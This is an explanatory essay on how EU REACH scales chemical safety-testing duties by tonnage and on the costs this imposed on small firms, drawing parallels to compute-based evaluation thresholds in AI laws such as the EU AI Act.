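# Scaling Safety-Evidence Duties to Cost: REACH Chemical Testing and AI Evaluation

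## What does it mean to scale an evidence duty to its cost?

REACH is the European Union's main law on industrial chemicals. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it and provide safety data, with more data required at higher volumes. A company that makes 5 tonnes of a dye a year must provide basic physical measurements, such as the melting point, and in many cases a few simple toxicity tests. A company that makes 5,000 tonnes of a solvent must provide all of these and much more, even if the solvent is less poisonous than the dye. The requirements for the solvent also include a written safety report, a 90-day study of laboratory rodents given the solvent, and a study of harm to unborn young.

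An evidence duty is a legal duty to produce and hand over safety data about a product, before or after it goes on sale. Its cost depends little on the product's sales. A 90-day study of the dye would take about as many animals and as much laboratory time as one of the solvent, but the dye brings in far less revenue to pay for it. Lawmakers can respond by adopting cost proportionality, the principle that the cost of an evidence duty should be proportional to what the product earns or what its maker can afford. The rival principle, risk proportionality, is that makers should owe more evidence for products that could do more harm. The two principles lead to the same result as long as products that earn little can also do little harm. Several laws on artificial intelligence lighten the duties of smaller developers, so the question of what to do when the principles conflict now arises for AI as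 well as chemicals.

### REACH in outline

REACH stands for the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. To register a substance, a company files a dossier with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). During evaluation, ECHA checks dossiers, and authorities can demand more information about substances they suspect are a risk. Authorisation covers substances of very high concern, such as known carcinogens, which companies may use only with permission. Restrictions are EU-wide limits or bans.

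The European Union's *No data, no market* (2006) rule, Article 5 of REACH, bars companies from making a substance in the EU or placing it on the market without a registration if the law requires one. REACH, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), rests on the principle that manufacturers, importers and the firms that use their chemicals must themselves ensure that the substances do not harm health or the environment.

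This reversed the earlier arrangement, in which public authorities had to assess the risks. The European Parliament's *Registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals (REACH); European Chemicals Agency* (2003), a summary of the original proposal, describes how uneven the old rules were. Companies had to test a new substance once they sold 10 kilograms of it. Substances already on the market in September 1981 were exempt from the same tests, though they made up more than 99% of the total volume. REACH brought old and new substances into one system that starts at one tonne, so it required more data on most chemicals and less on new ones sold in very small amounts.

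In Article 12 the European Union set the minimum data for each of four tonnage bands, by reference to annexes that list the studies.

| Yearly volume per manufacturer or importer | Annexes that apply | Examples of what the band adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 tonnes | VII | Melting point and water solubility; a test for mutations in bacteria |
| 10–100 tonnes | VII and VIII | A chemical safety report, which documents how to control the risks |
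| 100–1,000 tonnes | VII to IX | A 90-day toxicity study in rodents; a study of harm to unborn young |
| Over 1,000 tonnes | VII to X | In some cases, a cancer study |

The requirements are cumulative, according to HSENI, Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, so a company in a higher band must also meet the requirements of the lower bands. From 100 tonnes upwards, a company that lacks the more demanding studies sends ECHA a proposal to conduct them. ECHA examines the proposal before the tests begin, partly to prevent unnecessary or repeated animal experiments.

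Each company's band depends only on its own volume. If ten companies each make 9 tonnes of the same substance, 90 tonnes reach the market, but each company stays in the lowest band. A company that grows into the next band must tell ECHA at once what further information it will need. The duty can therefore increase as a product succeeds, though the extra data arrive only after more of the substance is in use.

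In the lowest volume band, the data a company must provide also depend on the substance's hazards and uses. A substance that was already on the market before REACH can qualify for a reduced data set, which consists of the physical and chemical measurements plus whatever health and environmental data the company already holds. It does not qualify if there is any indication that it may be a serious carcinogen, may damage genes or fertility, or may persist and build up in living things. It also does not qualify if it probably meets the criteria for some health or environmental hazard class and its uses spread it widely, for instance among consumers. ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) gives the example of a substance in a hobby glue. Consumers handle the glue, but database searches and computer predictions turn up no sign of hazard, so the reduced set is enough.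 If the company's own experience had suggested a hazard, it would have had to provide the full Annex VII set.

That is a small element of risk proportionality in a system of volume bands. Its obvious weakness is that it relies on existing information to decide whether anyone should gather new information, so a hazard goes undetected if nobody has looked for it and the predictions miss it.

### The counterpart in AI

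For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a toxicity study is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do seriously harmful things, such as help make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Testers may ask the model expert questions about dangerous pathogens, have it try to break into a practice computer network, or compare how well novices do a task with and without its help. A high score is fairly easy to interpret, but a low score is harder because better instructions or tools might have revealed an ability that the testers missed.

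Lawmakers need some way to decide which models call for such tests before anyone has run them. Many have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For common types of language model, a rule of thumb puts it at six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about

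6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

A developer can work this out in advance, much as a chemical company can count its tonnes.

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ operations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, companies that offer general-purpose models below the threshold mostly have transparency duties. Companies with models above it must also evaluate and test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The model in the example would fall below the threshold, but one with twice as many parameters and the same training data would exceed it. Some laws classify developers as well as models. California's SB 53, for example, applies its heaviest duties only to companies that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

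### Proportionate to what?

People who call a duty proportionate may mean that it scales with the commercial value of the product, the size of its maker, or the risk. These often rise and fall together, so they are easy to confuse. A few invented cases show how they differ.

Relief based on a product's earnings can favour a different firm than relief based on the maker's size. For example, a chemical group with 50,000 employees might make 5 tonnes a year of a dye that sells for €40 a kilogram, earning €200,000, while a firm with 30 employees makes 2,000 tonnes of a solvent at €2 a kilogram, earning €4 million. Relief based on earnings would go to the large group's dye, and relief based on size would go to the small firm's solvent. REACH's tonnage bands favour the large group here, requiring the lightest data set from it and the heaviest from the small firm.

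Commercial value is the least reliable guide to risk when a product is free. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's trained parameters, so anyone can run or change it, and may earn nothing from it. If the model can help someone plan a cyberattack, the lack of revenue doesn't limit the damage. Conversely, a solvent that earns millions can pose little risk if it never leaves sealed equipment.

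A start-up with ten employees might train a model that is unusually good at designing toxins, while a multinational releases one that sorts invoices. A rule based only on headcount would give the start-up the lighter duty, even though its model is riskier.

Tonnage is a rough stand-in for both revenue and exposure, so it does not fit neatly under any of the three headings. It would track revenue if all substances sold at the same price, and it would track how much of a substance people and the environment encounter if all were used in the same way, but prices and uses vary. A specialist catalyst at €2,000 a kilogram would bring in €10 million from 5 tonnes, more than twice as much as the small firm's solvent, and would stay in the lowest band. One person can therefore defend the bands as a way to spare unprofitable products, and another as a way to aim tests at the chemicals that people meet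 most. When the bands go wrong, the first person would want to lighten the duties on a cheap bulk chemical with thin margins, while the second would want more data on a low-volume substance that ends up in household sprays.

Training compute likewise reflects both a developer's budget and its model's capacity for harm. A developer that can afford 10²⁵ operations can probably afford some tests as well, and models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and so more able to cause harm. Once cheaper methods let a small company train a very capable model, it matters which of the two a threshold is meant to capture.

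### The principle in EU law

Proportionality also has a narrower meaning in EU constitutional law. Article 5(4) of the *Common Provisions* of the Treaty on European Union requires that the content and form of EU action go no further than the treaties' objectives require. The European Union's *Protocol on the application of the principles of subsidiarity and proportionality* (2016) requires drafters of EU laws to justify them as proportionate and give some assessment of their financial impact. Drafters must also take account of the need to keep burdens on businesses, citizens and governments "minimised and commensurate with the objective to be achieved".

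Both texts tie a burden to the objective of the law, not to what a product earns or what its maker can afford. A costly test on a substance with tiny sales can therefore satisfy the principle if the objective is important enough and no cheaper measure would achieve it.

The European Court of Justice's *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010) sets out three steps for applying the principle. First, a measure must be appropriate to a legitimate aim. Second, where several appropriate measures exist, lawmakers must choose the least onerous. Third, the measure's disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. But in fields that call for complex political and scientific judgements, the courts will strike down a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate".

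*Afton* shows how much room this leaves lawmakers. The EU had limited MMT, a manganese-based fuel additive, to 6 milligrams of manganese per litre of fuel from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. Afton, which belonged to a group that made MMT, argued that the limits amounted to a ban and that nobody had properly assessed the health risk. The Court agreed that the evidence was poor. No public or independent body had studied the health effects, and the industry studies reached widely different conclusions depending on whether carmakers or MMT producers had carried them out. The Court still upheld the limits, because the precautionary principle allows lawmakers to act against a plausible danger to health before anyone has fully demonstrated it. It also weighed the producers' economic interests and found that the limits were not manifestly disproportionate to them.

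The case concerned a limit on a product, which is a heavier intervention than a demand for data. A challenge to one of REACH's own evidence duties had failed a year earlier. Polymers, the long molecules that make up plastics, are exempt from registration, but companies must register the monomers, the smaller molecules that react to form them. Four companies contested this duty in *S.P.C.M. v. Secretary of State for the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs* (2009), and the European Court of Justice held that it was an appropriate means of achieving REACH's objectives. A case note, *Registration Requirements for Monomer Substances Integrated in Polymers under the REACH-Regulation* (2010), records that the court also rejected a complaint under the principle of equal treatment. Equal treatment looks like the more promising argument for a small company, since it forbids lawmakers to treat different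 situations alike without an objective reason.

EU law therefore permits tonnage bands and concessions to small firms, but its general principle of proportionality does not require them. The European Commission's *Extended Impact Assessment* (2003) presented the lighter regime for low volumes under the heading of proportionality, but that regime was a policy choice. Lawmakers could have chosen a single standard for all volumes, provided they could show why the aim called for it.

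### Three ways to lighten a duty

A lawmaker can ease the burden of an evidence duty by asking for less evidence, charging lower fees for the same evidence, or reducing the penalties for failures. All three reduce a company's actual or expected costs, but they differ in what the public learns.

The tonnage bands reduce the evidence companies must produce for lower-volume chemicals. The maker of the 5-tonne dye does not have to run the 90-day study, so nobody learns the result unless someone else runs it. The AI Act's simplified documentation forms for small and very small companies are harder to classify. Authorities lose no information if the forms only remove repetition, but if they leave out test results, they reduce the evidence as the tonnage bands do.

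Lowering fees does not change the evidence a company must provide. The recitals of the REACH fee regulation, as reproduced by EU Monitor, provide for reduced fees for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which in EU law have fewer than 250 staff and stay within set limits on turnover or balance sheet. Under the AI Act, the bodies that assess AI systems must also take a company's size into account when setting their fees. The Act also gives SMEs free access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies try out new products. These discounts do not reduce other expenses, such as the cost of laboratory studies.

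Reducing penalties for small companies leaves their formal duty unchanged. The AI Act caps fines at a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for most companies and whichever is lower for SMEs. With a cap of €15 million or 3% of turnover, an SME with a turnover of €20 million would face a fine of at most €600,000, rather than €15 million under the general rule. This protects a small company from a ruinous fine for an honest mistake, but it also reduces what a careless company would lose by skipping a test. If the test costs more than the likely fine, the company may not produce the evidence.

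Regulators can also use fees to reward companies for submitting more evidence. A company in REACH's lowest band that qualifies for the reduced data set may submit the full set instead, and ECHA says that doing so can save it the registration fee.

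## Why did the Commission ask for less data on low-volume chemicals?

In the *Extended Impact Assessment* published with its REACH proposal in October 2003, the European Commission said it feared that companies would stop selling some useful chemicals rather than pay to test them, and that chemicals sold in small amounts would disappear first. It therefore asked for less data on substances at 1–10 tonnes a year. The draft it had published for consultation that May asked for more, so comparing the two versions shows which tests the Commission dropped and roughly how much money this saved.

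### The withdrawal argument

Under REACH, a chemical company must decide whether each of its substances is worth the cost of registration. The Commission called this an investment decision. The company can raise the price of the substance, accept lower profits for a while, or take the substance off the market.

A test costs about the same at any volume, so the cost per tonne is highest at low volumes. Van der Jagt, Munn and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre estimated in *Alternative approaches can reduce the use of test animals under REACH* (2004) that testing would cost €255 per tonne for a substance made at 3 tonnes a year and €7 per tonne at 3,000 tonnes. These figures apparently spread the cost over ten years. The Commission warned that producers of substances under 100 tonnes might be unable to afford registration even if they spread the cost over several years, and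 it considered this danger greatest at 1–10 tonnes.

Losing a chemical does not always matter much. If customers would rather switch to a substitute than pay a little more, the chemical was probably not worth the cost of registering. The Commission's argument therefore depends on producers sometimes withdrawing chemicals that are worth more to users than registration would cost. The Commission thought this could happen because supply chains are long and companies guard their recipes. A pigment maker may sell to an ink maker, who sells to a packaging firm, and the pigment maker may never learn how badly the packaging firm needs the pigment.

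Evidence from Germany makes this plausible. For a study commissioned by the German Environment Agency, Fraunhofer ISI and Oekopol interviewed 24 companies that make or use paints and cleaning agents. Replacing a substance had cost between €10,000 and €150,000, according to their summary, *Analysis of the costs and benefits of the new EU chemicals policy* (2004). Registration at 1–10 tonnes would cost about €13,100. A producer could therefore save about €13,100 by dropping a substance and leave its customers with much larger replacement costs.

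The Commission also expected SMEs to withdraw more substances because they find it harder to raise money. A small firm may be unable to pay for registration now even if sales would eventually cover it. SMEs made up more than 95% of EU chemical firms in 2000 and accounted for 30% of production by value, and many made low-volume chemicals. Textile dyes were one of the Commission's main examples. Dye makers typically earned low margins on volumes of 1–100 tonnes, and several of the dyes and finishing agents that textile firms most feared losing had volumes below 10 tonnes.

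These premises support helping low-volume producers, but they do not show that the help should be fewer tests. Lawmakers can require producers and users to talk earlier if poor communication is the problem, and can allow more time or offer financial help if producers lack capital. The Commission did some of this by giving low-volume substances later deadlines and requiring companies to announce the substances well in advance, so that users could see which were at risk of being withdrawn. It also pointed out that users could pay for the tests themselves. Asking for less data is less targeted because it also covers substances that nobody was going to withdraw.

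The Commission could not single out the substances at risk because it did not measure each one's commercial value. It used tonnage as a proxy for value instead. Ostertag, Marscheider-Weidemann and colleagues (2004), in *Analysis of the costs and benefits of the new EU chemicals Policy*, the full report of the German study, object to equating low volume with low value, since speciality and fine chemicals earn the greatest profits. Tonnage did not closely match risk either. REACH is "no real risk-contingent system", according to an overview in the Commission's own assessment.

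### What the lighter rules saved

In a memo two weeks before it adopted the proposal, the European Commission (2003) put the direct cost to the chemicals industry at about €2.3 billion over 11 years, including about €0.3 billion in fees to the new chemicals agency. This was over €10 billion less than under the May draft. Companies that use chemicals would also face costs from higher prices and the search for substitutes. Greenpeace's *REACH impact assessment exposes industry scaremongering* (2003), a joint statement with other environmental groups, gives the total including these costs as €2.8–5.2 billion. The low end assumes that users find substitutes fairly easily.

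Most of the €10 billion saving came from changes that had little to do with low-volume substances. The Commission exempted polymers, which Ostertag and colleagues put at between 40,000 and 240,000. It also cut back safety reports, relaxed the rules for chemicals that companies transport and then convert into others, and reduced the duties of firms that use chemicals. About 30,000 substances still needed registration, roughly 20,000 of them at 1–10 tonnes. Mary Taylor of Friends of the Earth complained in the Greenpeace statement that dropping safety data on these 20,000 would save industry only €0.5 billion.

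The three laboratory tests that the Commission dropped account for only part of that sum. One checked whether a substance slows the growth of algae, another whether microbes readily break it down, and the third whether it damages chromosomes in mammalian cells. Van der Jagt and colleagues estimated that the average testing cost for a substance at 1–10 tonnes fell from €12,100 to €7,700. Across 20,000 substances, a saving of €4,400 each comes to €88 million. Their estimate of all testing costs under REACH fell by a similar amount, from €1,561 million to €1,476 million.

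The table combines their division of the remaining testing costs with the German study's average cost of registering one substance, which includes tests, paperwork and fees.

| Yearly volume | Testing cost, all substances | Registration cost, one substance | Registration cost per kilogram of one year's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 tonnes | €148 million (10%) | €13,100 | €13.10 to €1.31 |
| 10–100 tonnes | €369 million (25%) | €83,750 | €8.37 to €0.83 |
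| 100–1,000 tonnes | €399 million (27%) | €201,130 | €2.01 to €0.20 |
| Over 1,000 tonnes | €561 million (38%) | €252,450 | Under €0.25 |

Two-thirds of the substances would thus account for a tenth of the testing costs. The last column also supports the Commission's statement that the cost per tonne at 1–10 tonnes was now "of the same order" as at 10–100 tonnes. Registration would cost €4.37 per kilogram for a 3-tonne substance, €2.79 for a 30-tonne substance and €0.67 for a 300-tonne substance, so both lower bands remained expensive compared with 300 tonnes.

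An equal cost per tonne was still a larger share of the price for cheap chemicals than for expensive ones. In the German study, ingredients for cleaning agents sold for €0.70 to €3 a kilogram, while paint additives and pigments sold for €5 to €23.

### When does registration pay?

A simple calculation shows which substances the Commission had reason to worry about. Suppose a company pays a registration cost K today and then sells q tonnes a year for T years, with a margin of m euros on each tonne. Because money earned later is worth less than money now, the company discounts future margins at a yearly rate r. Registration pays if

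m × q × [1 − (1 + r)^(−T)] ÷ r > K

With ten years of sales and a discount rate of 5%, the part of the formula after q equals 7.72, so a margin of €1 a year is worth €7.72 today. For a low-volume substance, K is €13,100, so the company needs a margin of about €1,700 a year to break even. If its margin is a tenth of the price, it needs sales of about €17,000 a year. Break-even sales rise to €108,000 a year at 10–100 tonnes, €260,000 at 100–1,000 tonnes and €327,000 above 1,000 tonnes.

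At 5 tonnes a year, annual sales of €17,000 correspond to a price of €3.39 a kilogram. The cheapest pigment in the German study costs more than that, and the most expensive cleaning ingredient costs slightly less. At 1 tonne a year, the price must reach about €17 a kilogram, which many pigments would not. The Commission's concern was therefore realistic for cheap chemicals at very low volumes. It would apply to more chemicals if companies planned over a shorter period. With five years of sales and a discount rate of 10%, the required annual sales double to about €35,000.

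Restoring the three dropped tests would make fairly few substances unprofitable. Adding back their €4,400 cost raises the break-even point from €17,000 to about €23,000 in yearly sales, so only substances with sales between those two figures would be affected. The May draft also required paperwork that the Commission later removed. A higher estimate that allows for this paperwork would spread the whole €0.5 billion over the 20,000 substances, which adds €25,000 to each registration and raises the break-even point to about €49,000.

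In the earlier example, the large chemical group's dye has sales of €200,000 a year and could still be profitable after the full cost of registration at 10–100 tonnes. The lighter rules exempt it from those tests anyway.

The lighter rules also make testing costs rise sharply at 10 tonnes. A company that sells 9 tonnes at €5 a kilogram, with a margin of 50 cents, can comfortably afford the lowest band. To recover the extra €70,650 that the next band costs, it would need to sell about 18 more tonnes a year. A firm that could grow by only a few tonnes would do better to stay below 10, and the public would not get the extra data.

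### The rival forecasts

Industry groups predicted far more economic damage than the Commission did. Ostertag and colleagues review the main studies. Arthur D. Little, a consultancy working for BDI, the federation of German industry, forecast that Germany would lose 1 to 1.23 million jobs and that its industrial output would fall by 2.7–3.3%. For comparison, the whole EU chemicals industry employed about 1.2 million people. Mercer, a consultancy working for UIC, the French chemical industry association, forecast that France would lose 360,000 jobs and that its national output would fall by 1.6%, or €28 billion a year, for ten years.

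Reuters (2003) reported that the Commission dismissed such forecasts as "scare mongering", while the leaders of Germany, France and Britain sent it a joint letter about the plan's cost and workability. The Commission's own estimates had also been much higher earlier. The environmental news report *details of chemicals regime leaked*, from edie, describes an earlier Commission paper with an estimate of €14–26 billion in indirect costs up to 2020.

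Both consultancies' methods were open to criticism. Neither study compared REACH with what would have happened without it, even though chemical companies regularly drop and replace products anyway. Arthur D. Little asked companies to rank how exposed they were and then treated the ranks as measured quantities. It then estimated losses across the whole economy using a model in which firms do not adapt, even over more than a decade.

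Forecasts of how many substances companies would withdraw are more directly relevant to the lighter rules. Mercer expected companies to withdraw 10–30%. It compared registration costs with the revenue from each substance, assumed a 10% margin, and asked companies whether they would still register. Ostertag and colleagues thought this estimate was too high because Mercer had picked companies that REACH would affect heavily, and only 14 of them took part in the updated study. Based on company surveys, VCI, the German chemical industry association, expected companies to withdraw 20–40% of substances at 10–100 tonnes. The Commission expected withdrawals of 1–2%, which would amount to 0.5% of the value of all chemicals.

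Some of the disagreement is about what counts as withdrawal. A maker of cleaning ingredients told the German researchers that it would not register 40% of its substances. It expected only 5–10% of those to disappear from the market, because competitors would keep making the rest. Counting the substances that each company drops will therefore give a much higher figure than counting those that nobody sells any more.

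The Commission's forecast came from an economic model that did not distinguish between industries, and it assumed the lighter rules would apply. The assessment contains no matching forecast for the heavier rules, so it does not show how many substances the Commission kept on the market by asking for less data.

In February 2003, RPA, a consultancy working for the Commission, surveyed companies about which substances they would drop under the costs then expected, which ran to as much as €100,000 per substance at 1–10 tonnes. Large companies expected not to register 12% of their substances in that band, and SMEs only 6%. The Commission's argument about scarce capital would predict the reverse. The results at 100–1,000 tonnes did fit that argument, with 16% for SMEs and 3% for large companies. RPA did not define the "low-value" substances it asked about, so the percentages are hard to interpret,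 but they give little reason to think that small firms were in most trouble in the lowest band.

### The KPMG case studies

In March 2004 the Commission and industry associations agreed on further studies to settle some of these questions. An industry consortium commissioned KPMG's *REACH* (2005), which followed chemicals through the supply chains of carmakers, packaging firms and producers of materials such as steel and paper. Experts hired by the Commission checked the findings. Two environmental organisations in the working group that oversaw the study, the European Environmental Bureau and WWF, did not endorse its method or cost assumptions.

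KPMG made much the same calculation as the break-even example, using the future profits that companies themselves expected. It called a substance vulnerable if registration would cost more than the present value of those profits. It tested 74 substances this way and found 10 vulnerable. One was among the 43 substances from larger companies, and nine were among the 31 from two SMEs. One of these SMEs supplied the car industry. Vulnerable substances made up 17% of its whole range, and almost all of these were under 100 tonnes.

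KPMG's results support the Commission's concern about small firms better than RPA's survey does, though KPMG studied only two SMEs and chose companies partly for their willingness to take part. The results give less support to special treatment for the lowest tonnage band. On KPMG's assumptions, registration would cost €14,602 at 1–10 tonnes and €162,723 at 10–100 tonnes, so a 30-tonne substance would cost more per kilogram to register than a 3-tonne one.

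A vulnerable substance would not necessarily disappear from the market. Suppliers told KPMG that they also considered their relations with customers, and that they often used one substance in many mixtures and would rather register it than reformulate them all. Of the substances that KPMG's participants considered critical to their products, only two were vulnerable, and one of those belonged to a package that was profitable as a whole. KPMG found that losing a critical substance could cost users around ten times as much as registering it. It expected suppliers to keep such substances available if they knew what their customers needed and could absorb or pass on the costs.

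The premise about users is therefore partly right. Users could lose a great deal from a withdrawal, so they had begun to tell suppliers which substances to keep. The Luxembourg Presidency (2005), which chaired the talks between EU governments, discussed the findings at a workshop that May. It concluded that better communication would make withdrawals less likely and that the case studies gave no sign of fundamental flaws in the Commission's assessment. But the case studies covered too few companies to confirm the 1–2% forecast.

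### Did protection suffer?

The Commission wrote that the lighter regime would reduce costs "without diminishing the protection of health and the environment". Whether this is true depends on what one compares the regime with.

Compared with the old law, REACH required more data on most low-volume substances but less on new ones. From one tonne a year, the old law required new substances to be tested for short-term poisoning, skin and eye irritation, skin allergy and harm to fish, and required a study in which laboratory animals received repeated doses for 28 days. Van der Jagt and colleagues estimated that these tests used about 109 animals per substance. Under the Commission's proposal, the skin allergy test, which used about 23 animals, was the only vertebrate test left at 1–10 tonnes. Around 120 new substances entered this band each year. Alun Michael, a British environment minister,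 told Parliament that notifying one cost about £100,000 and that the proposal could reduce this to around £30,000 (Hansard, 2004).

Reducing animal experiments is a benefit in its own right, and many respondents to the consultation had asked for it. But the three tests that the Commission dropped after the May draft used no vertebrates, so the main benefit of dropping them was lower cost. Without these tests, a company could register a substance without finding out whether it persists in the environment. It might also miss damage to chromosomes, which the remaining bacterial mutation test does not measure.

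Fraunhofer ISI and Oekopol concluded that the data required below 10 tonnes were too limited to identify hazards systematically or to classify a substance for the effects of long-term or repeated exposure. The institutes recommended adding tests for short-term toxicity and biodegradation, which they thought companies could do without a significant extra burden.

The Commission answered such criticism with two arguments. It expected computer programs that predict a substance's effects from its structure to be ready before the low-volume deadlines. Scientists still disputed the value of these methods, so KPMG assumed little use of them. The Commission also argued that cheaper registration would encourage companies to develop new substances, which could replace older ones. Companies in the German study doubted this, because they expected any new substance worth developing to sell more than 10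 tonnes a year.

The Commission could not have shown that protection stayed the same, because it did not know how many of the 30,000 substances were dangerous. It did know that about 70% of the new substances assessed under the old law had at least one dangerous property. To illustrate the health benefits of REACH, it assumed that chemicals cause 1% of all disease and that REACH would prevent a tenth of that, which it converted into 4,500 lives saved a year. This calculation could not show whether protection stayed the same either, because it does not include the number of tests and gives the same result with or without the three tests.

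### The bargain over 1–10 tonnes

The European Parliament and national governments negotiated over the proposal until 2006, and the lowest band was a main point of dispute. At the Luxembourg workshop, Malta and Slovenia proposed reducing its data requirements further. Under their plan, a company would submit whatever information it already had, basic physical and chemical data, and a tick-box description of how people might be exposed to the substance. The new agency would then choose which substances needed more tests and review its criteria as new information came in. The two governments argued that low-volume substances are often speciality chemicals with few uses and limited exposure.

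This would have made the rules more proportionate to risk, since the amount of testing would depend on signs of danger. Other participants objected that there might be too little existing information to tell which substances deserved attention. They also asked whether the plan fitted one of the main aims of REACH, which was to gather a basic set of data on every substance above one tonne, and whether the agency could handle the extra work.

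Two members of the European Parliament who were steering the law through its committees wanted more data on low-volume substances. Lena Ek proposed adding tests for short-term toxicity in mammals, biodegradation and harm to algae. Hartmut Nassauer wanted tests for short-term toxicity and biodegradation on substances of any volume. The agency would then set priorities by risk. To offset the burden, he suggested abolishing registration fees for substances below 100 tonnes.

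The regulation that the EU adopted in December 2006 was a compromise. Its standard data set for 1–10 tonnes includes a test for short-term toxicity and restores the tests on algae and biodegradation. The test for chromosome damage stayed in the next tonnage band. But many older substances can use a reduced data set close to what Malta and Slovenia had proposed.

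## What has registration cost small firms, and do reduced fees help?

REACH set three deadlines for companies to register the substances they already sold: 2010 for volumes above 1,000 tonnes a year, 2013 for 100–1,000 tonnes and 2018 for 1–100 tonnes. Registration cost more than the Commission forecast but far less than industry feared. Small firms paid about as much per substance as large ones, mostly for data, paperwork and dealings with other companies. The EU has cut their fees steeply, but fees are a small part of most firms' costs, so the discounts save them little.

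### Forecast and outcome

The European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) puts the cost of the first two registration deadlines at €2.3–2.6 billion, against a forecast of €1.7 billion. The overrun came from the 2010 deadline, which was expected to cost about €1.15 billion in 2011 prices, according to the accompanying working document, *Annex 4 Implementation state of play* (2018). An industry survey put the actual cost at €2.1 billion, with a range of €1.1–4.1 billion. The 2013 deadline cost about €459 million, less than forecast.

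The forecast was too low partly because the law changed. The Commission had proposed voluntary joint registration, but the final law required companies that make the same substance to register together, which cost money to organise. The forecast also left out what companies pay each other for existing test data. The Commission's lower figure of €2.3 billion excludes these payments because the buyer's cost is the seller's income, but they are still an expense for small firms that buy data.

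The figure for 2013 comes from the European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015), a study by the consultancies CSES, RPA and Ökopol. They found that registering a substance cost less on average than forecast, but that companies had spent the money on different things.

| Average cost per substance at 100–1,000 tonnes, without fees | Forecast | Estimate for 2013 |
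|---|---|---|
| Tests and data | €135,036 | €33,922 |
| Preparing the dossier and coordinating with others | €38,487 | €82,915 |
| Safety data sheets, which tell customers how to handle the substance | €19,844 | €36,358 |
| Total | €193,367 | €153,195 |

Companies may have spent little on tests because they had more old data than anyone expected, or because they left out tests that the law required. The consultancies found evidence only for the second explanation. Germany's environment agency had screened 1,932 dossiers for substances above 1,000 tonnes and judged 58% of them non-compliant, usually on one or two points. Companies may therefore have saved some of the money by not supplying required evidence, and they will have to pay for that evidence later if authorities insist.

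Companies also submitted fewer animal studies than forecast. The European Commission reports that they had submitted 775 repeated-dose studies by March 2016. ECHA had ruled on proposals for another 359 studies. A 2003 forecast had predicted 4,751 for all three deadlines.

ChemSec's *Industry predicted the costs of REACH* (2019), a commentary by an environmental nonprofit, puts the total cost after the last deadline at €3 billion. Cefic, the European chemical industry association, had predicted €20–30 billion. ChemSec concludes that the Commission's 2003 estimate was about right, because €3 billion is 0.048% of the industry's sales over the period and the Commission had predicted 0.04%. However, the Commission called costs "higher than anticipated" in its own review.

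The two verdicts differ because one measures cost in money and the other measures it as a share of sales. In money, €3 billion is 30% more than the forecast of €2.3 billion, or 15% more once the forecast is converted to 2011 prices. A share of sales shows whether the industry as a whole could afford REACH, but not whether a firm with a turnover of €3 million could. It also doesn't reflect the number of substances registered, which was 21,601 when the Commission had expected about 30,000. The cost per substance was about €139,000, compared with a forecast of about €87,000 in 2011 prices. Part of that increase may be because many of the missing substances were low-volume ones with cheap dossiers.

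### What one registration cost a company

CSES and its partners interviewed 1,076 companies by phone in 15 countries and received 566 answers to a longer online questionnaire. SMEs made up more than half of each group. Only 206 companies could give a total for what registration had cost them, and only 86 of the online respondents gave enough detail for the €459 million estimate.

The table shows what the online respondents paid for each substance they registered, including fees, data, consultants and staff time. The figures cover one company's share of a joint registration, so the whole dossier may have cost much more.

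| Yearly volume | Median cost, SMEs | Median cost, large firms | Number of SMEs and large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 tonnes | €20,000 | €19,333 | 5 and 14 |
| 10–100 tonnes | €45,000 | €50,000 | 12 and 11 |
| 100–1,000 tonnes | €50,000 | €50,000 | 39 and 46 |
| Over 1,000 tonnes | €80,000 | €61,943 | 19 and 22 |

Small and large firms paid similar amounts in the three lower tonnage bands. The averages differ more at 1–10 tonnes (€40,309 for SMEs and €32,825 for large firms), but the SME average covers only five firms, too few to support a conclusion. An equal cost is a heavier burden for a small firm, which has fewer sales to recover it from. In the same questionnaire, 28% of SMEs and 15% of large firms reported deciding to withdraw specific products from the market in response to REACH costs.

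Data, including tests and payments for other companies' studies, was the largest cost of registering a substance at 100–1,000 tonnes, making up 19% of SMEs' costs and 22% of large firms'. Preparing the dossier accounted for 16% and 20%, and organising the joint registration for 14% and 12%. ECHA's fees were 11% of costs for SMEs and 19% for large firms, or 14% over all respondents. The rest was spent on safety assessments, safety data sheets and contact with customers.

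Firms hired consultants for many of these tasks, so consultants are not listed as a separate item. Smaller firms told interviewers that they could hardly register without one. They also found it hard to judge consultants' value, since the most expensive did not always do the best work and cheap ones could take many hours. In a small company, the owner or the only research chemist often handles REACH, and the company rarely records that time in its accounts. One British family firm reported that its owner had travelled to Brussels 17 times in two and a half years to deal with authorisation, a later stage of the law.

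The questionnaire did not break down costs for the lower bands, but RPA estimated them for 2018 with a computer model that simulated registrations one substance at a time. RPA deliberately modelled a worst case, in which companies could not replace any required test with a computer prediction or with data on a similar substance. At 1–10 tonnes, the full registration cost an average of €13,427, close to the 2003 forecasts. At 10–100 tonnes, it cost €252,605, about three times the German study's figure of €83,750. Data and safety documents made up 52% of the cost in the lower band and 89% in the higher one.

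A single animal test accounts for much of the increase at 10–100 tonnes. The test screens for harm to fertility and unborn young. The 2003 forecast priced it at the equivalent of €24,000, but laboratories were charging about €97,000. The forecast also assumed that predictions would make the test unnecessary for 58% of substances, but the law requires it even when a prediction shows no hazard. In this worst case, a company that crossed the 10-tonne line faced a cost almost 19 times as high, so the incentive to stay below it was stronger than the 2003 figures suggested.

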